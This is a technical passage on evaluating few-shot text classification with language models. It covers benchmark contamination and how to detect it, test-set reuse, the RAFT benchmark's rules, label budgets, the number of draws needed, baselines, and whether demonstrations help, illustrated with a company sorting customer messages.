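Most models people use today have been through instruction tuning, in which their makers train them after pretraining on many tasks written as instructions with good answers. These can include tasks that researchers later use as tests.

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, searched the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models built from Meta's LLaMA. They looked for labelled examples of 16 classification tasks, and compared each model's score with LLaMA's. These are the cases where they found more than one example:

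| Model | Task | Labelled examples found | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Entailment, two classes (RTE) | 33 | +10.6% |
| Vicuna | Entailment with pronoun puzzles (WNLI) | 33 | +7.7% |
| Vicuna | Does the sentence answer the question? | 28 | +10.0% |
| Alpaca | Film-review sentiment | 8 | +14.6% |
| Alpaca | Metaphors in news headlines | 4 | +7.2% |

Scores rose in all five cases where the search found labelled examples in the tuning data. Where it found none, scores rose in only 4 of 18 cases and fell by about 2% on average. This is good evidence that a few dozen labelled examples in the tuning data affect scores. Vicuna was tuned on 33 entailment examples, and FewGLUE provides 32 examples for a whole task, so a "zero-shot" entailment score for Vicuna depends on about as many labels as a 32-shot score for a model without that training.

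Whether a model is off-the-shelf therefore depends on the task. Vicuna is not off-the-shelf for entailment, but it may well be for sorting customer messages. T0's training excluded nine data sets, so it is off-the-shelf for those, although its training on related tasks makes its results on them multi-distribution. The company benefits from this earlier training and has no reason to avoid it. The problem is using a benchmark score to predict how well a model will do on the company's messages, because the model may have been trained on the benchmark but has never been trained on the company's three classes.

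The simplest test is to check whether the model's developers list the task in their training data. For example, Google's technical report on MedGemma lists the training splits of four medical data sets among the sources for the model's later training. Wu and colleagues used all four and one other, and for two of the four, even their test sets came from the training split. They can't determine the exact overlap because Google has not released a list of the individual questions.

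Overlap does not always produce a high score. Before further fine-tuning, MedGemma got 34.9% on one of those two data sets, where each question has four options. If it had trained on those questions, it had not memorised most of the answers.

When a model's makers publish nothing about its training data, a researcher can ask the model to produce examples of the task. Li and Flanigan point out that success proves the model has seen the task's data, but failure doesn't rule it out. They also counted how often each model exactly reproduced the reference answers in Spider, a data set for turning questions into database queries. The count had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, which they took as evidence of contamination. But an exact copy of a reference answer is also a correct answer, so better models would produce more of them even without having seen the data.

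### Benchmark examples in the pretraining data

Contamination means that a model's training data included benchmark examples. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes leaks of the text alone from leaks of the text with its label. Leaked test examples can inflate any score. In few-shot evaluation, leaked training examples matter too, because a model trained on thousands of them is not learning the task from only k per class.

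*Infini-gram mini* (2025) traces benchmark leaks on the web to benchmarks that were originally drawn from web pages, quizzes that reuse benchmark questions, and papers and blogs that quote them as examples. In most of the contaminated entries it found, the question and the answer appeared together.

Researchers have several ways to look for leaks:

- **Matching text.** A program searches the pretraining data for runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. GPT-3's developers looked for runs of 13 tokens and GPT-4's for runs of 40, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). The procedure in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses runs of 8 to 13, cuts out each match with up to 200 characters on either side, and discards a document that this splits more than ten times. Matching needs access to the training data and misses rephrased text.
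- **Comparing paraphrases.** STAMP, a statistical test, compares how a model handles the original text with how it handles several rewritten versions. A clear advantage for the original suggests that the model has seen it.
- **Asking the model to recognise the original.** Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, give the model an original example, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none of these". The test needs only the model's answers.

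The quiz has to correct for models that simply prefer one position in a list. Golchin and Surdeanu first run it with synonym versions only, then put the originals in positions that the model rarely chose. Suppose the model picks option B for 10 of 100 questions in the first run, and for 60 when B holds the original. The upper estimate of contamination is 60%, and the lower one corrects for chance:

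(0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 56%

A fourth approach uses the probability that the model gives to the text, since models find familiar text more predictable. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how well this works with a model that researchers had deliberately contaminated with known test items. The table shows the chance that the simplest detector ranks a leaked item above a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing:

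| Times the item appeared in training | Pronoun puzzles | Exam questions | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 64 or 256 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

None of the detectors tested did much better on items that appeared once. A negative result therefore rules out heavy repetition but not a single exposure.

Wei and colleagues propose that model makers add a few test items to the training data on purpose, a known number of times, and use them to calibrate the detector. About ten items were enough. The makers can then correct the score by counting each test item as

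P(leaked) × P(correct without the leak) + (1 − P(leaked)) × observed result

If the model answers an item correctly, has an 80% chance of having seen it, and would have had a 50% chance of answering correctly without the leak, the item counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 instead of 1. Only the model's makers can make this adjustment, so it does not help someone who downloads a finished model.

### Recent measurements

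Older benchmarks show much stronger signs of contamination than newer ones. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, ran STAMP and a version of the quiz on seven recent models. STAMP's figure is the share of model–language pairs it flags:

| Data set | Originals recognised in the quiz (chance is 20%) | Flagged by STAMP |
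|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (PAWS-X) | 32.6% | 67.9% |
| School maths (MGSM) | 30.9% | 45.5% |
| Knowledge (Global MMLU) | 17.5% | 1.7% |
| Knowledge (INCLUDE) | 18.8% | 1.0% |
| Knowledge (MILU) | 21.7% | 0.0% |

The same data sets look worst under both methods, but the results can differ from those of other tests. Earlier studies flagged all seven models they checked on FLORES, a translation benchmark, while STAMP flagged only 1.2% of pairs. The name of the data set in the quiz's prompt can also distort the result. When Uppadhyay and colleagues changed only that name, recognition on the same 100 items changed by 1 point for one model and 23 points for another.

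Most users can't test a model for contamination themselves, and model makers reported a contamination test for only 3 of the 23 recent releases in the same audit. All three were open models.

*CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested classification more directly. It rewrote the test texts of five tasks, including paraphrase, entailment and emotion in tweets, around recent news while keeping the labels. Without demonstrations, three proprietary models scored 5.4% lower on the new texts and eight open models 3.6% lower. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Contamination could explain the drop, but the new texts may also be harder. Human reviewers judged 94% to 97% of a sample accurate, depending on the task, so a few wrong labels could also account for part of it.

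They then deliberately leaked the original test sets to the eight open models. Adding the test texts and labels to the ordinary training set raised F1 by 7.6 points on average, while leaking the texts without their labels lowered it by 0.5 points. This suggests that test-set leaks in classification are mainly a concern when they include the labels.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, got a different result on film-review sentiment. Further pretraining on the benchmark's texts alone raised a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 73.2% to 81.9%, and adding the labels raised it to 90.2%. Training on the texts alone raised InstructLM, another small model, from 28.7% to 91.6%. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, far above 28.7%, so the extra training must have done more than help InstructLM remember reviews. It may have taught the model to answer in the expected form.

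Xu and colleagues also convert signs of contamination into a risk factor between 0 and 1, and multiply accuracy by one minus that factor. For the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the factor was 0.5, which cut a score of 92.9% to 46.4%. That is again worse than guessing, so the adjusted figure can't be an estimate of the model's real accuracy, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The factor is better read as a warning about the benchmark.

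### Tasks newer than the model

The most intuitive test for contamination is to use a task created after the model's training data was collected. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models this way, from GPT-3 to Vicuna. Of the 192 combinations of model and data set, 136 involved a data set older than the training data and 56 a newer one. The models were much more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common label when the data set was older. On the newer data sets, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

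To check whether newer data sets were simply harder, Li and Flanigan looked at the scores of fine-tuned models on the same data sets, and found no trend with release date. They also noticed that one step in the GPT-3 series, to a later instruction-tuned version, raised scores on data sets from before 2021 but lowered them on later ones, whereas a general improvement should have raised both.

Those models are now very old, and recent comparisons show no such collapse. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tests current models on extracting facts from 60 news documents, 27 of them newer than the models' training data. GPT-5 got 86.7% right on the newer documents and 80.0% on all 60, which implies about 75% on the older ones. The newer documents were probably easier because they came mostly from large outlets with a uniform style.

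*FIRE-Bench* (2026) separates tasks by difficulty to avoid this problem. It asks AI agents to rediscover the findings of research papers, and scores them with F1. For the agent based on GPT-5, the averages were:

| Difficulty | Older than the model's knowledge | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Some of the differences are positive and others negative, and they are small compared with the spreads of 9 to 23 points reported for most of these averages. With only 40 tasks in total, the test could fail to detect a moderate effect of contamination. Neither comparison involves few-shot classification, but they make it unlikely that current models do well only on tasks they have already seen.

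A model may have trained on test data that was released after its stated cut-off date. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that stated cut-off dates may be incomplete and that copies of a text may have circulated earlier. Its own texts need regular replacement because they become less useful as new models train on them. Labels can also leak when researchers try out a data set on a model before releasing it. Li and Flanigan found that later GPT-3 versions did unusually well on a data set of central-bank statements that was officially released after the cut-off. Its creators had tried it out on GPT-3 beforehand, and OpenAI may have trained on what they sent.

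*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) therefore advises researchers not to share their labels until the experiment is over. The company is in a good position here because its messages have never been public and it can label a new batch sent a month after the model's release.

### Repeated use of one test set

Labels can also influence a result through researchers' memory of earlier scores. Wu and colleagues tuned their coefficient on development questions only, then scored the chosen version on the test questions. They still call their results retrospective, because they had evaluated earlier versions on the same test questions before they designed the final, wider search. The earlier scores may have influenced which values they tried.

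Such a detail can matter a lot when the differences are small, as they are in Wu and colleagues' paper. Their method averaged 53.4% across the five data sets, compared with 52.0% for a random choice from the same shortlist of questions, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. They also tried 26 combinations of data set and coefficient for their method but did not tune the competing methods this way. In one data set, four test questions were also in the pool of training questions. Wu and colleagues removed them from the test, but every selection they had trained on contained at least one of the four.

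To help readers judge a result, Perez and colleagues want papers to report how many times the researchers saw test scores before settling on the method, ideally once. They also recommend running any further comparisons on the validation set, and only after the final test. Since outsiders can't verify this, they suggest that benchmarks release a few labelled examples and keep a large test set private.

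### RAFT's rules and their gaps

RAFT, the benchmark of eleven practical tasks, follows this design. Alex and colleagues released 50 labelled examples per task, instructions like those they gave to human labellers, and unlabelled test texts. Anyone can upload predictions, and the benchmark scores them weekly so that people learn less from repeated attempts.

Weekly scoring slows reuse of the test set but does not stop it. A team could submit 52 equally good versions in a year and report the best. If scores are around 80% and the versions' errors are independent, the best average over all eleven tasks would be about one point too high. On the smallest task, with 150 items, the best score would be about seven points too high. Differences of several points in the overall average, such as T-Few's lead over PET, are therefore much less likely to come from such selection than differences on a single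 small task.

RAFT withholds its test labels, but those for nine of its eleven tasks are publicly available elsewhere, and Alex and colleagues only discourage people from looking for them. RAFT dates from 2021, so any current model's training data could include these labels. The other two tasks, on the risks of AI research and on types of semiconductor organisation, offer a rough check. If a new model's lead over older ones is much larger on the nine tasks with public labels than on these two, contamination is a plausible reason. The check is not very precise, because these two test sets have only 150 and 449 items.

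RAFT's rules also allow training on other labelled data sets, so PET's settings could come from three other tasks. Systems may search the web, even for information newer than the data set, because Alex and colleagues had no practical way to restrict searches by date. RAFT leaves out one data set of political claims because searching a fact-checking site would have answered every question. A submission contains only predictions, so nobody can check how many labels were used to produce it.

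Everyone gets the same 50 labelled examples. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it can't show how much a score would change with a different random sample.

Some newer benchmarks handle contamination better than RAFT but do not test learning from a few labels. Uncheatable Eval regularly replaces its texts, but it measures how well a model predicts raw text and works only for models without instruction tuning. CoreEval automatically updates real classification tasks, but its comparison of old and new texts used no demonstrations. Combining CoreEval's fresh texts with RAFT's limit of 50 labels would test a current model much better than either benchmark alone.

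## A fair protocol and an honest count of labels

Even on a benchmark with fresh texts and few labels, a researcher can try ten prompts and report the best one. A fair protocol therefore specifies in advance what the researcher may choose and which labels may guide the choice.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has a benchmark with thousands of labelled customer messages and wants to estimate how well a company would do with 16 per class. The procedure has six steps:

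1. Before scoring anything, write down the model, the candidate prompts and settings, the rule for choosing among them, the baselines and the main comparison.
2. Draw 48 messages at random from the training part of the benchmark, with at most 16 per class.
3. Choose one candidate using only those 48 messages, for example by leave-one-out cross-validation.
4. Run the chosen candidate once on test messages.
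5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new draws, as often as the computing budget allows.
6. Report the mean and standard deviation over the draws, the number of draws, every candidate and the label budget.

The experiment uses many labels, but no single score depends on more than 48 of them, so the label budget stays at 48. This holds only if the researcher chooses the prompt separately for each draw. Someone who runs 30 draws and keeps the prompt with the best average has used 30 × 48 = 1,440 labels to choose it.

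Splitting one set of examples several ways does not replace drawing new sets. Zheng and colleagues split the same 64 examples four times and reported the standard deviation over the four models. Their training halves overlapped, so this figure probably understates how much the score would change with a different 64 labelled examples.

A written plan is more convincing if the researcher can prove that it didn't change. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, planned 35 statistical tests and recorded a hash of their plan and code, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files. They also disclosed that some earlier trial runs used test data, mainly from a financial sentiment task, and that they amended the plan once after the first test predictions. The disclosure matters because their tests of how two models cope with changing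 class frequencies found significant differences only on that financial task.

Perez and colleagues give recommendations for true few-shot research, each of which closes a particular loophole:

| Recommendation | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Report every prompt and setting considered, and the rule for choosing | Readers can't tell a planned prompt from the luckiest of fifty |
| Count all validation examples as examples the method used | A large development set disappears behind a small k |
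| Send the finished method straight to the test and report the number of test runs, ideally one | The test set becomes a development set |
| Use a validation set for further comparisons only after the test | Those comparisons influence the method |
| Choose settings again, from the few examples, if earlier work tuned them on the same benchmark | Labels reach the method through earlier papers |

They define a validation example as any example that helped to decide the prompt, the training objective, the decoding strategy or the model architecture. A researcher who chooses the learning rate with the 48 but changes the loss function after looking at 500 labelled messages has used 500 labels.

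Each draw needs its own test run, so with several draws, the advice to test once has to mean one run per draw, with no change to the method between runs.

### How many draws and how many test messages

The reported mean depends on both the draws of 48 examples and the test messages. If every draw has its own random test messages, the standard error of the mean is approximately

SE = √( (s² + p(1 − p)/n) / E )

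where E is the number of draws, n is the number of test messages per draw, p is the average accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of the classifiers' true accuracy between draws.

If accuracy is 80% and varies between draws of labelled examples with a standard deviation of 5 points, one draw tested on 300 messages gives a standard error of 5.5 points. Using ten times as many test messages lowers it only to 5.1 points, while averaging ten draws with 300 test messages each lowers it to 1.7.

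If all the draws share one test set, more draws can't remove the error that comes from that set. With 300 shared messages, the standard error from the test set could be as high as 2.3 points, which happens when all the classifiers fail on the same messages.

Computing time limits both numbers. Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, worked out how to divide it for a few-shot benchmark. Earlier work had used anything from 1 to 1,000 draws. They described the cost of a data set as

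C = E × (a + b × n)

where a is the time to prepare a classifier for one draw and b is the time to test it on one example. Each draw needed about 95 to 98 seconds of fine-tuning on one graphics processor (GPU), while a test example took roughly a tenth of a second. New draws were therefore expensive and extra test examples cheap.

For each way of dividing a budget, Bragg and colleagues simulated 1,000 evaluations. They gave each simulated draw its own true accuracy, with a spread of 5 points around the average, and made each answer right or wrong at random. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval from the results and checked whether it contained the true average, repeating this for averages from 30% to 95%.

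With more than 60 draws, the intervals contained the true value between 94% and 96% of the time at every budget. With few draws they were less reliable, because five scores give a poor estimate of their spread. If the scores are roughly normal, a researcher with only five draws should at least multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96.

The smallest budget that allowed enough draws was 36 GPU-hours. Raising it to 48 narrowed the intervals by 13%, and further increases narrowed them by another 9%, 7% and 5%. Bragg and colleagues chose 48 hours, with 90 draws and about 470 test examples per draw.

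The formula for the standard error gives nearly the same answer. FLEX tests on twelve data sets, so 48 GPU-hours leave four hours for each. Timings close to theirs, and an accuracy of 80%, give these results:

| Draws | Test examples per draw | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21,400 | 2.2 points |
| 30 | 2,900 | 0.9 points |
| 90 | 470 | 0.56 points |
| 120 | 165 | 0.54 points |
| 140 | 33 | 0.72 points |

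Anything from 90 to 120 draws is about equally good. In general, the best number of test examples per draw is

n = √( (a/b) × p(1 − p) / s² )

With prompting, most of the model runs in a draw go to choosing the prompt. Leave-one-out cross-validation of eight prompts on 48 messages takes 384 runs, and each test message takes one more. The formula then gives about 157 as the best number of test messages per draw. A researcher limited to 10,000 runs could make 18 draws with about 170 test messages each, for a standard error of 1.4 points.

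The simulation probably assumed too small a spread. When Bragg and colleagues ran their own model on the benchmark, the standard deviation between draws ranged from 3.2 to 10.5 points across the twelve data sets and averaged 7.9. Part of this spread arises because FLEX varies the number of examples per class from 1 to 5 and, on some data sets, the number of classes. With a standard deviation of 7.9 points, the mean of five draws would have a standard error of 3.5 points, which is too large to separate most competing methods.

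The company has only one draw, and its result can easily be 5 or 10 points away from a published average. A paper should therefore report the spread between draws as well as the mean.

### Comparing two methods on the same draws

Testing two prompts on the same messages makes them easier to compare. Using the same draws helps too, because an unusually helpful draw tends to help every method. Here are made-up accuracies for two methods that share their draws and test messages:

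| Draw | Method 1 | Method 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 71 | 3 |
| 2 | 81 | 79 | 2 |
| 3 | 78 | 74 | 4 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 2 |
| 5 | 73 | 71 | 2 |
| Mean | 78.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |

Both methods used the same five draws, so the comparison is paired and the relevant spread is the standard deviation in the last column, 0.9 points. The standard error of the 2.6-point difference is therefore 0.9/√5 = 0.4 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.7 points. If each method had used its own five draws, the standard error would have been about 3 points, and the difference would have been weak evidence that one method is better.

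Pairing helps less when two methods work best with different kinds of examples, as prompting and fine-tuning may. Bragg and colleagues recommend publishing the score of every draw so that later researchers can make paired comparisons too.

A reliable difference can still be too small to matter. Luo and colleagues ran paired tests across 6,000 image tasks and found that elaborate ways of adapting a model often had a negligible practical advantage over plain fine-tuning.

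The number of comparisons also matters. Even if no real differences existed, thirty-five tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false positives on average. Iqbal and colleagues used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many.

### Three methods called "16-shot"

Suppose the company considers three ways of sorting its messages:

- Method A puts 48 labelled messages in the prompt. Its developers chose the wording on a development set of 500 more.
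- Method B uses the same 48 messages and nothing else. It chooses its wording by cross-validation on them.
- Method C searches a pool of 10,000 labelled messages and shows the 48 closest to each new message.

Each prompt contains 48 demonstrations, so a paper could describe any of the three methods as "16-shot". Their label budgets are very different:

| Method | Labels in the prompt | Label budget | Labels per class, on average |
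|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 48 + 500 = 548 | 183 |
| B | 48 | 48 | 16 |
| C | 48 | 10,000 | 3,333 |

If A scores 86% and B scores 82%, the four-point gap could come from a better method or from A's 500 extra labels. The researcher can find out by giving both methods the same number of labels. They could choose A's wording using only the 48 messages, or give B all 548 labels, in a longer prompt or as training data.

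With a pool of 48 labels, method C would show the same 48 messages every time, so it would only be a version of B with a different order. At 548 labels, a fair test would compare A with a version of C that searches a pool of 548, and both with a model fine-tuned on the same 548. At 10,000 labels, C needs to outperform a classifier trained on all 10,000.

An unequal comparison is still informative if the method with fewer labels scores higher. If B scored 90% and C scored 88%, the company would have good reason to prefer B, since C had over 200 times as many labels.

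The counts for A and B also leave out any messages that the staff labelled and then discarded to get 16 of each class.

A more informative report gives a method's score at several numbers of labels. Iqbal and colleagues did this for a fine-tuned DeBERTa and compared it with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option its user lists and needs no labelled examples. For hate speech, DeBERTa clearly overtook Jev between 100 and 250 labels. On HWU64, which sorts requests to a home assistant, it did so between 2,500 and 5,000. On CLINC150, a similar task with 150 classes, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set of 14,939. On these last two tasks, every system chose from about 20 classes that always included the right one, which is easier than choosing among all the classes.

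Those budgets don't include the labels used for model selection. At every budget, Iqbal and colleagues used the full development set to choose the learning rate and the saved version of DeBERTa. For hate speech that set has 1,921 examples, so the "250-label" classifier depended on 2,171 labels. They therefore repeated the comparison, counting the labels used for model selection toward the budget. The result for HWU64 stayed the same. On CLINC150, a small open model fine-tuned on 2,500 labels had narrowly beaten Jev, but it no longer did under the stricter rule.

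Published comparisons can also favour fine-tuning. Maggini and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually beats prompting, but their fine-tuned models had 645 to 45,066 training examples, while the prompts contained only a few. That finding is useful to someone with thousands of labels, but it doesn't help a company with 48.

### Baselines

A few-shot score needs three baselines: the same model without demonstrations, a randomly chosen prompt, and another kind of learner given the same number of labels.

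Comparing the selected prompt with a random one shows what the selection rule contributes. After fixing the method, the researcher picks one of the candidate prompts at random for each draw and tests it on the same messages. If the selected prompts do no better, as in many of Perez and colleagues' experiments, the researcher can drop the selection rule and use all the labels for demonstrations.

The obvious learner with the same budget is a classifier fine-tuned on the 48 messages. A simple classifier that uses a pretrained text encoder is cheaper. If either does as well as the prompt, the company may prefer it because it costs less per message.

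Comparison with a baseline without demonstrations shows how much the labels contribute. In FLEX, a model that had trained on other labelled tasks scored 71.0% on average with no examples of the new task. The same model without that training scored 69.3% with a few examples. The earlier training helped more than the examples here, which the few-shot scores alone would not show.

### Whether demonstrations still help

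The baseline without demonstrations matters more as models improve. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared prompts with no demonstrations and with four on five classification tasks, from news topics to sarcasm. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen3-8B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations | Gain |
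|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answer | 88.7 | 89.8 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 88.5 | 90.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 66.4 | 72.5 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 75.7 | 83.0 | +7.3 |

GPT-5 gained on all five tasks in both conditions, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Qwen3-8B gained much more on average, though its direct answers got 3 points worse at sorting questions by type.

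Other experiments found no gain from demonstrations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would do better. Three demonstrations changed its accuracy by +0.2 points at low reasoning effort, −0.6 at medium and −0.7 at high.

Demonstrations can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 154 contract clauses, asking whether each was a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, the model answered "yes" to almost everything and got 53.9% right. With only the rule and the question, it got 92.9%. Reporting only the few-shot score would have made the model look little better than chance at this task.

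In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, two of the five models did best on news topics without any demonstrations. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, fell from an F1 of 0.907 to 0.635 with two demonstrations and recovered only to 0.785 with five. The smaller Llama 3.1 rose from 0.525 with none to 0.865 with one. All the prompts used one fixed set of demonstrations, listed class by class, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of that set and its order.

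Demonstrations of worked solutions can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For each question they retrieved similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. One demonstration lowered accuracy in mathematics by about 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses in science were smaller, at 4 to 8% with three demonstrations. The models often treated a similar problem as the same one and copied its steps. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

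Part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations comes from scoring errors. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that common evaluation programs took the last number in a model's output as its answer to a school maths problem. Without demonstrations, models often put the answer in a marked box and then wrote more, so the programs counted correct answers as wrong. After the researchers fixed this, recent models did as well or better without demonstrations, while older and weaker ones still benefited from them.

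*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* describes a scoring error that put prompts with demonstrations at a disadvantage. A program failed to find the label in Llama 3.3's longer answers, and fixing the program raised the model's score by up to 206%. A fair comparison therefore needs to extract labels with the same reliable method for prompts with and without demonstrations, and to report how many answers the program couldn't read.

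Demonstrations still help current models when the task is unfamiliar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to track positions on an invented graph whose points were named after fruits, then predict the item two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, and all three commercial models tested improved substantially. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), demonstrations raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.55 to 0.65. ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

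The company's task lies between these cases. GPT-5 hardly needs examples to recognise a message about a bill. But the staff may count a wrong bill caused by an outage as a fault, and the model can learn that rule only from an instruction or a demonstration.

The comparison with the baseline must also follow the protocol. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) tested models on predicting how people travel. For each model, it compared the best result from between 1 and 10 demonstrations with the result from none. Choosing the best of several few-shot results but having only one zero-shot result makes demonstrations look more useful than they are.

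### Checking a system before using it

A company must also label some messages to check whether its classifier is good enough to use. These labels don't count toward the label budget as long as they don't influence any choices about the classifier, so the company can report that it used 48 labels to build the classifier and 300 to check it.

The check should use a random sample of real messages. A sample of 300 gives a rough measure of overall accuracy but is too small for rare classes. If 5% of messages are cancellations, the sample will contain about 15, and the estimated share of cancellations that the classifier catches will have a standard error of about 10 points. Halving that error takes about 64 cancellations, or 1,280 random messages. Measuring how many of the classifier's cancellation alerts are correct takes far fewer labels, since the staff can label 64 alerts directly.

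If the classifier fails the check, the company can add the 300 messages to its training examples, change whatever it likes, and check the new version on a fresh batch. The label budget rises to 348, and the new batch is a fair test because the company hasn't used it to make any choices. This is easier for a company than for a researcher with a fixed benchmark, because new messages arrive every day.

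Repeated checks still make a lucky pass more likely. If the company requires 80 correct answers out of 100, a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% will pass about 15% of the time. If the company tries five such classifiers, each on a new batch, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. The company should record how many versions it has checked, for the same reason that Perez and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of test runs.

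A check also measures accuracy for only one mix of classes. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage. The overall accuracy is

accuracy = Σ (share of the class) × (share of that class classified correctly)

Suppose the company's classifier correctly labels 90% of billing messages, 80% of faults and 50% of cancellations. When the messages are 60% billing, 35% faults and 5% cancellations, its accuracy is 84.5%. If a price rise changes the mix to 40% billing, 20% faults and 40% cancellations, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 72%. If the company has recorded the results for each class, it can calculate the new accuracy without labelling a new check set, as long as the messages within each class stay similar.
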